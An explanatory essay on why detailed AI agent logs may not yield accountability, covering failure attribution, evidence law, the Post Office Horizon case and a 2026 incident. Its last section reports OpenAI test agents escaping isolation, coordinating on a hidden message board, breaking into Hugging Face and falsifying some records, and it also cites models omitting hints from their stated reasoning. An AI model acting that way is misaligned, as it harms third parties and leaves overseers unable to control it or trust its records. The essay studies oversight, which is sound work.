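# Why abundant logs of AI agent behavior may not yield accountability

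## Agent logs, accountability, and the claim that one secures the other

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things, with little step-by-step direction from a person. The software around an agent usually keeps a log, an automatic, time-stamped record of what the agent received, did and produced. A good log lets an investigator reconstruct a mishap in more detail than a human employee could supply from memory. Many laws and policy proposals also rely on a separate claim, that such records will lead to someone being held accountable for the harm agents cause. But a log has no effect until a person reads it, and the reader may not know whose agent it was, or may have no power over the owner.

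### What an agent's log contains

An agent usually has a developer, the company or person that builds the model or the agent, and a deployer, the person or organization that runs the agent for its own purposes. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from researchers at the British and American government AI institutes and several other bodies, describes an agent as a system that uses tools such as a web browser, runs in a loop and works out for itself how to complete a task. On each pass through the loop, the log can record the instructions given to the model, the model's responses and commands, whatever the tools returned, and details such as times and error codes.

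In this invented example, a customer asks a travel company to find a flight to Lisbon. The company's agent finds one and then buys a non-refundable ticket with the customer's card on file. The log entry below loosely follows the format that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for agents that delegate work to one another, with a few fields added.

| Field | Entry | What it records |
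|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 2026-11-12T09:41:07Z | The moment of the purchase, in universal time |
| Workflow ID | trip-88213 | The whole job to which this step belongs |
| Parent step | trip-88213/6 | The earlier step that triggered this one |
| Calling agent | planner-02 | The agent that asked for the booking |
| Acting agent | booker-07 | The agent that made the booking |
| Instruction | "Find a flight to Lisbon on 3 December" | The customer's request, as the agent received it |
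| Permissions | Search fares; pay up to £2,000 | What the company's software allowed |
| Tool call | Pay £1,840, fare LIS-4471, card on file | The command that spent the money |
| Human approval | None required | Whether a person had to confirm |
| Outcome | Completed; non-refundable | The airline system's reply |
| Record hash | 9f3c…a1 | A fingerprint of this entry and the previous one, which exposes later edits |

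An entry like this gives good traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records what happened and which system did it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions that an auditor should be able to answer from a record: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. An auditor could answer the first two well from this entry, and the hash helps with the last. Compliance is less clear, because the permissions covered payment but the customer asked only for a search. To show who was responsible, the entry lists planner-02 and booker-07, which are names of software. No field records the travel company's legal name, country or bank balance, or which employee set the £2,000 limit.

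### What accountability requires

The word "accountability" grew out of bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required England's property holders to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents recorded the results in the Domesday Books. The landowners also had to swear fealty to the king, so he had the means to act on the list. Mark Bovens retells this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), then defines accountability in modern government as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

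The relationship has three stages. The actor informs the forum about its conduct, the two debate whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, and the forum judges. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include sanctions. Bovens includes them because, he argues, the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody imposes, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. His threshold for a sanction is fairly low. Bad publicity can count, and so can a penalty from someone other than the forum, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

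Transparency alone does not meet the definition of accountability, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. A private log falls even further short, since outsiders may not know it exists.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies this account to AI. The forum questions whoever is responsible for the AI system, such as the company that built or operates it, and can reward or punish them. Kun's historical model is the Magna Carta of 1215, under which any four of twenty-five elected barons could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, backed by military force if he refused. Kun writes that "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." He also adds a stage after the sanction, in which someone changes the AI system, because accountability is meant to improve future conduct.

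Two of his cases show why each stage matters. The Houston school district scored its teachers with a proprietary algorithm and used the scores to help decide dismissals and merit pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software reached a score. The teachers eventually won in court, a forum with real power, and the district dropped the algorithm about ten years after introducing it.

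The other case concerns pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. It invited outside auditors and helped them understand its code. The auditors checked, among other things, whether the company correctly tested its models against an American guideline that no group's selection rate should fall below 80 percent of the highest group's. The company passed. Kun treats this as accountability done well, although he notes that there was no debate stage and that the only sanction was publication of the results, after the company had 30 days to fix any problem. The case is also an easy one because pymetrics volunteered for the audit.

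### The case for logs

The optimistic argument starts from the fact that human decisions leave little evidence. A rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination has to prove what the recruiter was thinking, and recruiters can lie about their reasons or may not know them. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that software could make such cases easier to prove. Its answer to the common complaint that algorithms are opaque is that an investigator can run a program to see what it does, though it accepts that reading the code will not reveal this.

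The screening software they discuss consists of two programs. A "trainer" learns from data on past employees and produces a "screener", which scores new applicants. People choose the outcome that the trainer should predict, the information it may use and the past cases it learns from. Each choice leaves evidence that a court can demand. An investigator can change one feature of an application, run the screener again and see whether the score changes. An outside expert can also repeat the training from the same starting point. If the result is much more accurate than the firm's version, that would suggest tampering or neglect.

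In the United States, a firm may not prefer men as managers because, in its experience, women more often leave within five years. This holds whether a person or software applies the rule. Kleinberg and colleagues expect it to be very hard to prove that a human recruiter did so. With software, an investigator can check whether the training algorithm had access to applicants' sex and, if it did not, test whether the same effect arose indirectly.

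Their conditions are that firms must store every component, including the training data, and open them to examination and experiment. At a minimum, the records must be available for discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. They concede that some firms do not keep what an investigator would need, particularly where data arrive in huge volumes, as in online advertising, and that vendors resist disclosure to protect their products. On the cost of keeping records, they point to American financial regulation after the 2008 crash, which required records of every transaction in a $400 trillion swaps market.

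An agent's log is in some ways richer than a screener's files, since it can include instructions and intermediate reasoning in ordinary language. Re-running the agent is harder, because its purchase depended on fares and web pages that may have changed within the hour. The larger difference is that Kleinberg and colleagues propose better evidence for a system of accountability that already exists. A plaintiff in a discrimination case knows the employer's name, has a statute to rely on and can go to a court with powers of discovery, while someone harmed by an unknown agent may have none of these.

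Proposals for agent logs nonetheless make a similar case. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early one, recommended activity logs partly because they could tie an agent's behavior to a specific user's choices after an incident. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan want developers and deployers to keep logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and to give them on request to investigators of incidents such as unauthorized purchases. They note that public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Delay is a weak objection, at least to the recording itself, since Nian and colleagues found that checking actions before execution and writing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

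The idea now has broad institutional support. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. In May 2026, scientists, AI companies and government bodies met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and the meeting produced ten principles for managing agents. One is auditability, which means that authorized parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. The drafters argue that without records, people have trouble investigating agents, verifying compliance or holding anyone to account. However, they add that better technical methods would also need stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms behind them.

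Other papers come closer to equating the record with accountability. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) defines accountability as keeping an agent's decisions and actions attributable and explainable, so that the organization running it can find failures and assign responsibility. Under this definition, the organization judges itself from its own records. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) says that a company can move quickly "because it can defend every decision" if it records who acted on a model's output, who could have overruled it and what followed. This assumes that someone is entitled to make the company defend its decisions.

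Nian and colleagues make the most careful version of the claim, which is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This makes records necessary but leaves open whether they are enough. Even necessity is slightly too strong in Bovens's sense of accountability, because the traveler with the unwanted ticket might get a refund using a card statement, without anyone opening the log. But Nian and colleagues also define accountability as an auditor's ability to determine from the record whether the system complied and who was responsible. That definition includes neither a forum nor a sanction, so a good enough log nearly guarantees accountability under it. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is about which definition to use, though people who have lost money to an agent presumably care about accountability in Bovens's sense.

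### When the record stands in for responsibility

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses Bovens's definition of accountability and concludes that a log may serve as evidence within an accountability procedure but cannot be the procedure. It warns that logs may be treated as a substitute. An agent is useful when nobody has to watch each step, so checking happens later and often falls to the users and bystanders least able to do it. Meanwhile, the organization can point to a detailed log. More logging then looks like progress on accountability even if nobody has gained the power to question the organization, stop the agent or have harm repaired.

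They examined how the field describes its own controls in 63 public documents about agents: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. Of these, 37 clearly included monitoring or traces, 6 a checkpoint before a consequential action, 4 an independent check on the agent's work, and 2 a means of recovery. Only one clearly described how an affected person could challenge an action and get a review, and it concerned contestable AI design in general rather than a particular agent system.

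These counts call for caution because Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their technical detail, a single coder did the main classification, and the systems may have undisclosed controls. Research papers also have little reason to describe a complaints process. The 17 other documents showed the same pattern, with clear traces in 9 and a route for challenge in 1, but that is a small group. The audit supports the claim that public accounts of agents cover recording far more than redress. It does not measure whether organizations with good logs become less answerable, so the substitution effect is still only a plausible argument.

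The Lisbon ticket fits their analysis. Every field in the log could be accurate even if the customer never saw the cancellation terms before the purchase. If the agent had also canceled a companion's seat, that person might not know an agent was involved, and would have no reference number to quote in a complaint. Shi and DiFranzo want each consequential action to carry an identifier that affected people can use, linked to a named reviewer and a remedy. They do not recommend recording everything, because exhaustive logs expose workers and customers to surveillance and can still be useless to the person with a complaint.

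### Six steps from an act to a consequence

Even complete logs would leave several obstacles to accountability. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, attribute the problem to three conditions: no single party controls the whole causal chain, agents act faster than people can intervene, and legal rules written for human decisions fit agents badly. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that identifying the human behind an agent is not enough, because that person must also be locatable, solvent and within jurisdiction.

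It helps to treat accountability as a sequence of steps, any of which can fail. Kun draws it as a Markov chain, a diagram in which each move from one state to the next has some probability. As a made-up example, suppose there are six steps, starting with recording, and each has an 80 percent chance of succeeding if the previous one did. The whole sequence then succeeds with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. Perfect recording would raise that to 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If any later step always fails, the probability is zero however good the log is.

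The six steps below break Bovens's accountability relationship into parts that can fail separately. His questioning stage happens in the forum, at the fifth step. The steps don't always occur in sequence, since a customer may need a court order to see the log.

1. Software records the act. The log has to contain the fields that matter and survive until somebody wants it.
2. Someone reads the record. In the example the travel company holds the log, and the customer has the grievance.
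3. Someone traces the act to a person. "booker-07" has to lead to a named individual or organization.
4. That person is liable, meaning that the law requires them to pay or accept punishment for the harm. The candidates here include the travel company and the developer of its model.
5. A forum has jurisdiction, the legal power to decide the matter and bind that person. A customer in one country may be complaining about a company in another.
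6. Someone enforces the decision. An order to repay £1,840 is worth little if the company has closed or keeps its money where the court cannot reach it.

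## What a log can and cannot prove

To establish what happened from a log, an investigator has to find out which events the software recorded, put entries from different computers in order, work out which event caused the harm, and get a court to accept the result. More logging helps a great deal with the first two tasks and less with the others.

### Putting the record together

A log contains only the events that somebody programmed the software to record, in the form the software received them. In the Lisbon example, the entry "Completed; non-refundable" is the airline system's reply as the travel company received it. It is good evidence that the reply arrived and weaker evidence of what the airline did. The page of fares that the agent compared is gone unless someone chose to save a copy. Missing entries are also ambiguous. If a log contains no human approval, nobody may have approved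 the purchase, or staff may approve purchases in a chat program that the log does not cover.

Timestamps can't always prove the order of events, because computers' clocks disagree slightly. If each company's clock may be up to two seconds wrong, timestamps show which of two events came first only when they differ by more than four seconds, and an agent can take many actions in that time. Links between entries are more reliable. If one company records sending message 5512 and the other records receiving it, the sending came first, whatever the clocks read. The "parent step" field in the Lisbon log provides such links within one company's system. Without them, a log can't prove the order of some events. That rarely matters, but it would if the customer had canceled at about the moment when the agent paid.

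Now suppose that a separate company, a ticket agency, runs booker-07. The travel company's planner-02 hands the job over, and neither company's software stores the message. An investigator who obtains both logs can assemble this much:

| Whose log | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Travel company | 09:41:01 | planner-02 receives "Find a flight to Lisbon on 3 December" |
| Travel company | 09:41:02 | planner-02 contacts an outside agent; message not stored |
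| Ticket agency | 09:41:07 | booker-07 pays £1,840 for fare LIS-4471, non-refundable |
| Travel company | 09:41:12 | planner-02 receives "Ticket issued" |

These entries fit two explanations. Planner-02 may have changed "find" to "book", and the agency's agent, booker-07, followed that instruction. Or planner-02 may have asked only for a search, and booker-07 bought the ticket anyway. The first explanation suggests the travel company is at fault, and the second suggests the agency is.

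Evidence multiplies the odds between two stories by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one story divided by its probability under the other. These four entries are equally likely under both stories, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Ten thousand more lines about how each agent compared fares might barely change the odds, but the one missing message would show which story is true. If both companies had stored the message and their copies matched, neither could easily claim that the other had rewritten it.

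### The argument for recording every handoff

The best case for more logging rests on this gap. In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan argues that liability rules for AI agents assume a single agent with an identifiable developer, directed by a person who authorized it to act. In newer systems, a coordinating agent splits up the user's request and picks specialist agents, often from other companies, while the job is running. No human chose that combination, and the deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf.

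California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan notes that when three companies' agents interact, the statute does not specify which company loses that defense. Courts can divide liability among several wrongdoers, but they need to know what each contributed. She considers the lack of traceability the crux of the problem, because without a record of the instructions and data that passed between agents, a plaintiff faces a "near-impossible task" in showing which one caused the harm.

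She wants regulators to require that every handoff leave a record of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Some of the tools already exist. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has published conventions for tracing agents' actions and tool calls. In her view, the law still needs to require the use of such tools.

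The argument for recording handoffs is strong, because one short message can settle a case that large amounts of other data cannot. However, Srinivasan asserts that handoffs typically go unlogged without measuring it, and they are probably logged more often within one company's system than between companies.

Her other proposals show the limits of logging. She accepts that even perfect logs cannot connect an act to the responsible company unless each agent has a verifiable identity. She also suggests that legislators could create a presumption that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. Under that rule, the traveler could win without a handoff record, and the developer would have a good reason to keep one. So the missing record is decisive mainly where the law makes the injured person prove which agent was at fault.

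### Finding the mistake in a complete log

Even if a log records every handoff, someone still has to decide which step went wrong, a task that researchers call failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as finding the earliest step whose error ultimately caused a team of agents to fail, given a transcript in which each step is one agent's output. Step accuracy is the share of transcripts in which a tool picks exactly that step. Agent accuracy is easier to achieve because the tool only has to pick a step by the same agent. For example, if planner-02 makes the error that causes the failure at step 4 and the tool picks planner-02's harmless message at step 9, the result counts as correct for agent accuracy but not for step accuracy.

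Zhang and colleagues started this line of research in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced Who and When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed tasks. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that 126 of the logs come from agent teams assembled by an algorithm and 58 from Magentic-One, a team designed by people. Human experts labeled the logs over several rounds until they agreed. Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to identify which agent caused each failure and at which step. The highest accuracy was 53.5 percent for the agent and only 14.2 percent for the step.

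Results had improved by late 2026, but not enough to decide a lawsuit. *DeFA* (2026) re-tested one of the original methods, in which a model judges the log one step at a time. In the best of its three sets of results, the method found the exact step of the mistake in 27.2 percent of logs and the right agent in 46.7 percent. Counting answers within three steps of the mistake raises the first figure to 60.9 percent.

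*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method that models how an error spreads from one step to the next, and reports the best step accuracy on both parts of the dataset. Every method it compared was still markedly less accurate at naming the right step than the right agent. In a comparison version of the tool, a language model screened the log directly. This version named the right agent in 53 percent of the Magentic-One logs and the right step in 19 percent.

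Each figure is for a method run with a particular model, so a stronger model might do better. The dataset is also small enough that one Magentic-One log accounts for 1.7 percentage points, so modest differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

Who and When Pro is a larger dataset that also addresses a deeper problem with the original, whose labels came from experts judging causes after the fact. *ReCast* (2026) explains how the dataset's creators produced 12,326 failed runs. They took a successful run, inserted an error at a known step, and kept the run only if the error made it fail. This resembles the legal "but for" test of causation, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Researchers can apply the test here because they can rerun the task, which an investigator usually cannot do with a purchase made last month.

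Real mishaps can also have more than one cause. If planner-02 sent a vague request and booker-07 failed to ask for confirmation, correcting either mistake might have saved the money. DeFA notes that even some of the artificial failures have several acceptable answers. A court handles this by asking who had a duty to do what, and a transcript doesn't contain that answer.

Test conditions can also make a tool look better than it would in a real investigation. *BLADE* (2026) withholds the correct answer to the task and any data that would reveal where the researchers inserted an error. This is closer to an investigator's position, because a customer's complaint does not describe what the agents should have done. *Error-Propagation Modeling* notes that longer transcripts usually make attribution more ambiguous, and the disputes that reach a court may well involve long transcripts.

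How much these errors matter depends on who ran the agents. If one company ran them all, the traveler can bring a claim without knowing which agent failed, though the company's engineers need to know which step went wrong in order to fix it. If two companies ran them, picking the wrong agent means blaming the wrong company. A tool that often gets within three steps of the mistake could save a human investigator days of reading, but its answer is a poor basis for a verdict.

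### Reading the agent's stated reasons

Many logs include the agent's written chain of thought, but this text may leave out the reasons for the agent's actions. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic, tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint to the answer, such as a remark attributed to a professor. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

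Both models are now old, and an exam question with a planted hint is a narrow test. A model may need to reason more openly when it works through a long task. The result is still a warning for courts. If a log contains the sentence "The customer wants the cheapest ticket, so I will buy it now," it is good evidence that the model produced that sentence, but much weaker evidence that this preference led to the purchase. The recorded instruction and the recorded payment are safer to rely on than the explanation between them.

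### Getting the record into court

A party who wants to use a log in court must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they say it is. Rule 901(b)(9) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets them do this by describing the system that produced the record and showing that it gives accurate results. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify an electronic record in writing instead of testifying. The hash in each entry helps to show that nobody changed the file.

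Authentication is a fairly low standard, and it is easy to confuse with reliability. A log can come unaltered from the travel company's server and still be wrong about the purchase. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses the criticism that the rule's text confuses the two. According to an October 2025 memo to the committee responsible for the rules, abolishing the rule could have unintended effects on simpler machine-made evidence.

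The next obstacle is hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. Courts tend to exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker, although there are many exceptions, including one for routine business records. Automatic records often avoid the problem because they have no speaker. In May 2026 a South African high court considered cell phone records that the state had introduced without calling a witness from the network, Vodacom. According to Polity's *The witness you may not need* (2026), the court confirmed that such records can count as real evidence instead of hearsay, depending on how they were created.

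An agent's log contains different kinds of entries. The system records the timestamp automatically. The customer's instruction is a human statement, but the customer would offer it to show what the company's agent received, so its truth is not at issue. The difficult entries are the model's own factual claims, such as "The customer has accepted the cancellation terms."

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the American federal rules, thinks the hearsay rule probably does not cover AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The false sentence about the cancellation terms could therefore fall outside the hearsay rule for the same reason that it is hard to challenge.

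In response, the committee proposed a new rule, Rule 707. Existing Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. It also governs AI output that an expert witness relies on, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers the output directly, or through a witness who, in the committee's phrase, merely "pressed the button". The first draft of Rule 707, which UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces, applied Rule 702's standards to any machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, but exempted the output of basic scientific instruments.

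Such a rule probably wouldn't cover most of a log, since nobody needs expertise to testify that a payment went through at 09:41. But it would cover the output of a program that reads the log and names the agent at fault, because that is the kind of opinion an expert would give. The accuracy figures for failure attribution would then give the other side plenty of grounds to challenge it.

Rule 707 is not in force. It was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Some commenters saw no problem yet and wanted to wait. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the phrase "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Bar Association called the whole rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still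 Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft and decided not to move it forward. The new version covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In June the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Until then, a party challenging AI output offered without an expert must rely on rules written for other kinds of evidence.

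### The Post Office Horizon case

The worst result in court is for judges to accept a wrong record that the accused cannot dispute. This happened on a large scale in Britain with Horizon, the accounting software used in Post Office branches. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, had to make up any cash shortfall, and Horizon reported shortfalls that did not exist. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. In the 11 years before that, there were 90 such convictions.

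A change in the law made these cases easier to prosecute. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had barred computer evidence from criminal trials without proof that the computer had been working properly. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, asked for views on dropping this requirement. Computer Weekly has reported that the Post Office was one of the prosecuting organizations the commission consulted. The commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the Law Gazette writes that the Post Office "got its way". From 2000, courts presumed that a computer had been operating correctly.

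A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, explains that a court treats the computer as working perfectly unless someone can show why it was not. A subpostmaster could see that the accounts were wrong but could not inspect the software. The Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the evidence of faults.

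The convictions had other causes besides the presumption. The Post Office investigated and prosecuted many of the cases itself and failed to disclose known problems with Horizon to defendants. The new software and the new rule came into use at about the same time, so we cannot tell from the jump in convictions how much each contributed.

Horizon completed all six steps from an act to a consequence, even though its records were false. The software recorded shortfalls, the Post Office read the records and traced each shortfall to a named person, the law made that person liable, and courts with clear jurisdiction passed sentences that the state enforced. Tamper-evident logging would not have helped with the software's own errors, because a hash cannot show that an entry was wrong from the start.

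The same thing could happen with agents. Suppose a software fault put the line "Instruction received: book" in the ticket agency's log. If a court presumes the log is correct, the travel company has to find the fault in another company's system. The accused party therefore most needs to be able to test the records that are most useful for assigning blame.

Parliament has since quashed the Horizon convictions but has not abolished the presumption. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on the subject, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, from January to April 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption. The text appears in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Courts could still have admitted computer evidence that nobody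 challenged or could reasonably challenge, but they would have had to be reasonably satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable.

One worry about such a rule is that computer evidence is now so common that proving each system reliable could severely delay the courts. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, replied that criminal courts in France, Germany and India had not ground to a halt under their own requirements. He took these examples from a letter the minister had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication.

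Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister. Arbuthnot believed the minister would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, the detailed rules for running criminal cases. The bill became law in May without the amendment.

Those rules may not be enough. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) for June 12 have no item on computer evidence, but they record the committee's view that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions. The presumption about computers is also common law. If the same reasoning applies, new rules could require earlier disclosure and a fair chance to challenge a record, but could not remove the presumption. The amendments the committee signed that month did not change the parts of the rules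 on expert evidence and hearsay.

The Post Office is opposing an appeal over Capture, the floppy-disk accounting system that some branches used before Horizon. In the March debate, which Westminster Brief reproduces, one peer said the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position on Horizon. Another asked how a person caught out by a glitch could make their case "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged".

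## Who holds the logs and who can read them

The organization that runs an agent usually holds its log. It decides which staff can read the log and, unless a law or a court intervenes, which outsiders can. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had an enormous record of what the agents did. Over the next four months, outside researchers and state governments tried to read it. The researchers had no legal power but seem to have seen far more of it than the states did.

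### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

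OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report published with it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
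| July 5 | After an outage, staff discover that agents have compromised an internal service, and take it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity in its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects that activity with the break-in at Hugging Face |
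| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its agents were involved |

People at OpenAI had looked at part of the record three times before the attack. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although another team had noticed one in May. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

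The volume of data was part of the problem. Reuters, citing four people familiar with OpenAI's practices, reported that the company often ran several tests at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the output. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states quoted this report in a letter to OpenAI.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack, but in both, the victim, Hugging Face, detected it before OpenAI, which held the agents' logs. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit in November, says that by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control days later from Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report instead credits the company's own alert on July 19. It says OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about exposed passwords and other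 credentials, then worked out that the two events were connected.

Hugging Face had records too, and counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker in its interim report. But a victim's records mostly cover its own servers. The agents' instructions, their reasoning and the earlier warnings were in OpenAI's files.

### An inquiry by invitation

Within days, people called on OpenAI to open those files. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted the company to release the details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI had already promised to publish a technical report after finishing its own review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

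On July 29 OpenAI also agreed to an outside inquiry. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, the last ending on August 16.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, which left out the first warnings in May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the test contributed. They did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its plans to prevent another.

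OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they worked from data that OpenAI supplied at their request and interviews with nine of its researchers. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could no longer use the model either. The investigators could therefore study what the model had done, but could not test how it would behave in slightly different circumstances.

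For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it searched more simply for any agent that had used the main message board, and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. Greenblatt later wrote that the investigators' understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" once they had the fuller set. Nobody has suggested that the first selection was dishonest, but it gave the investigators a materially different picture, so an outside reader needs some say in how the holder chooses the records.

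The final set had gaps as well. METR estimates that it covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board between July 7 and July 13. The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Agents had also falsified some of the records.

### Too much for three people to read

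The investigators had the transcripts but could not read most of them. The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts had only one million tokens, together they would contain about 975 million words. Three people reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need almost 11 years of working days to read them all.

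They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators also struggled to check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR also says that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made the attackers' behavior look better than it was. The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but were not confident they would have caught any.

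METR thinks that a capable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. OpenAI raised the investigators' rate limit for its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute at their request. Access to the logs was useful mainly because it came with this computing power. A regulator that obtained the same records would need a similar budget and, ideally, another company's model to read them.

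### What the access was worth

In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders and describe the three investigators as among the most respected people in their field. But Jackson and Ford object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They accept that there could have been good reasons for the limits, given how much material there was and how little time, but think OpenAI should not have been the one to set them.

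The investigators called the exercise "an excellent precedent". They had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way, and they described the company as very forthcoming. METR's report says that, apart from the cuts it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But Cotra also wrote that the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer their data or invite investigators in. Jackson and Ford take a similar position and mention several proposals for making outside scrutiny less voluntary.

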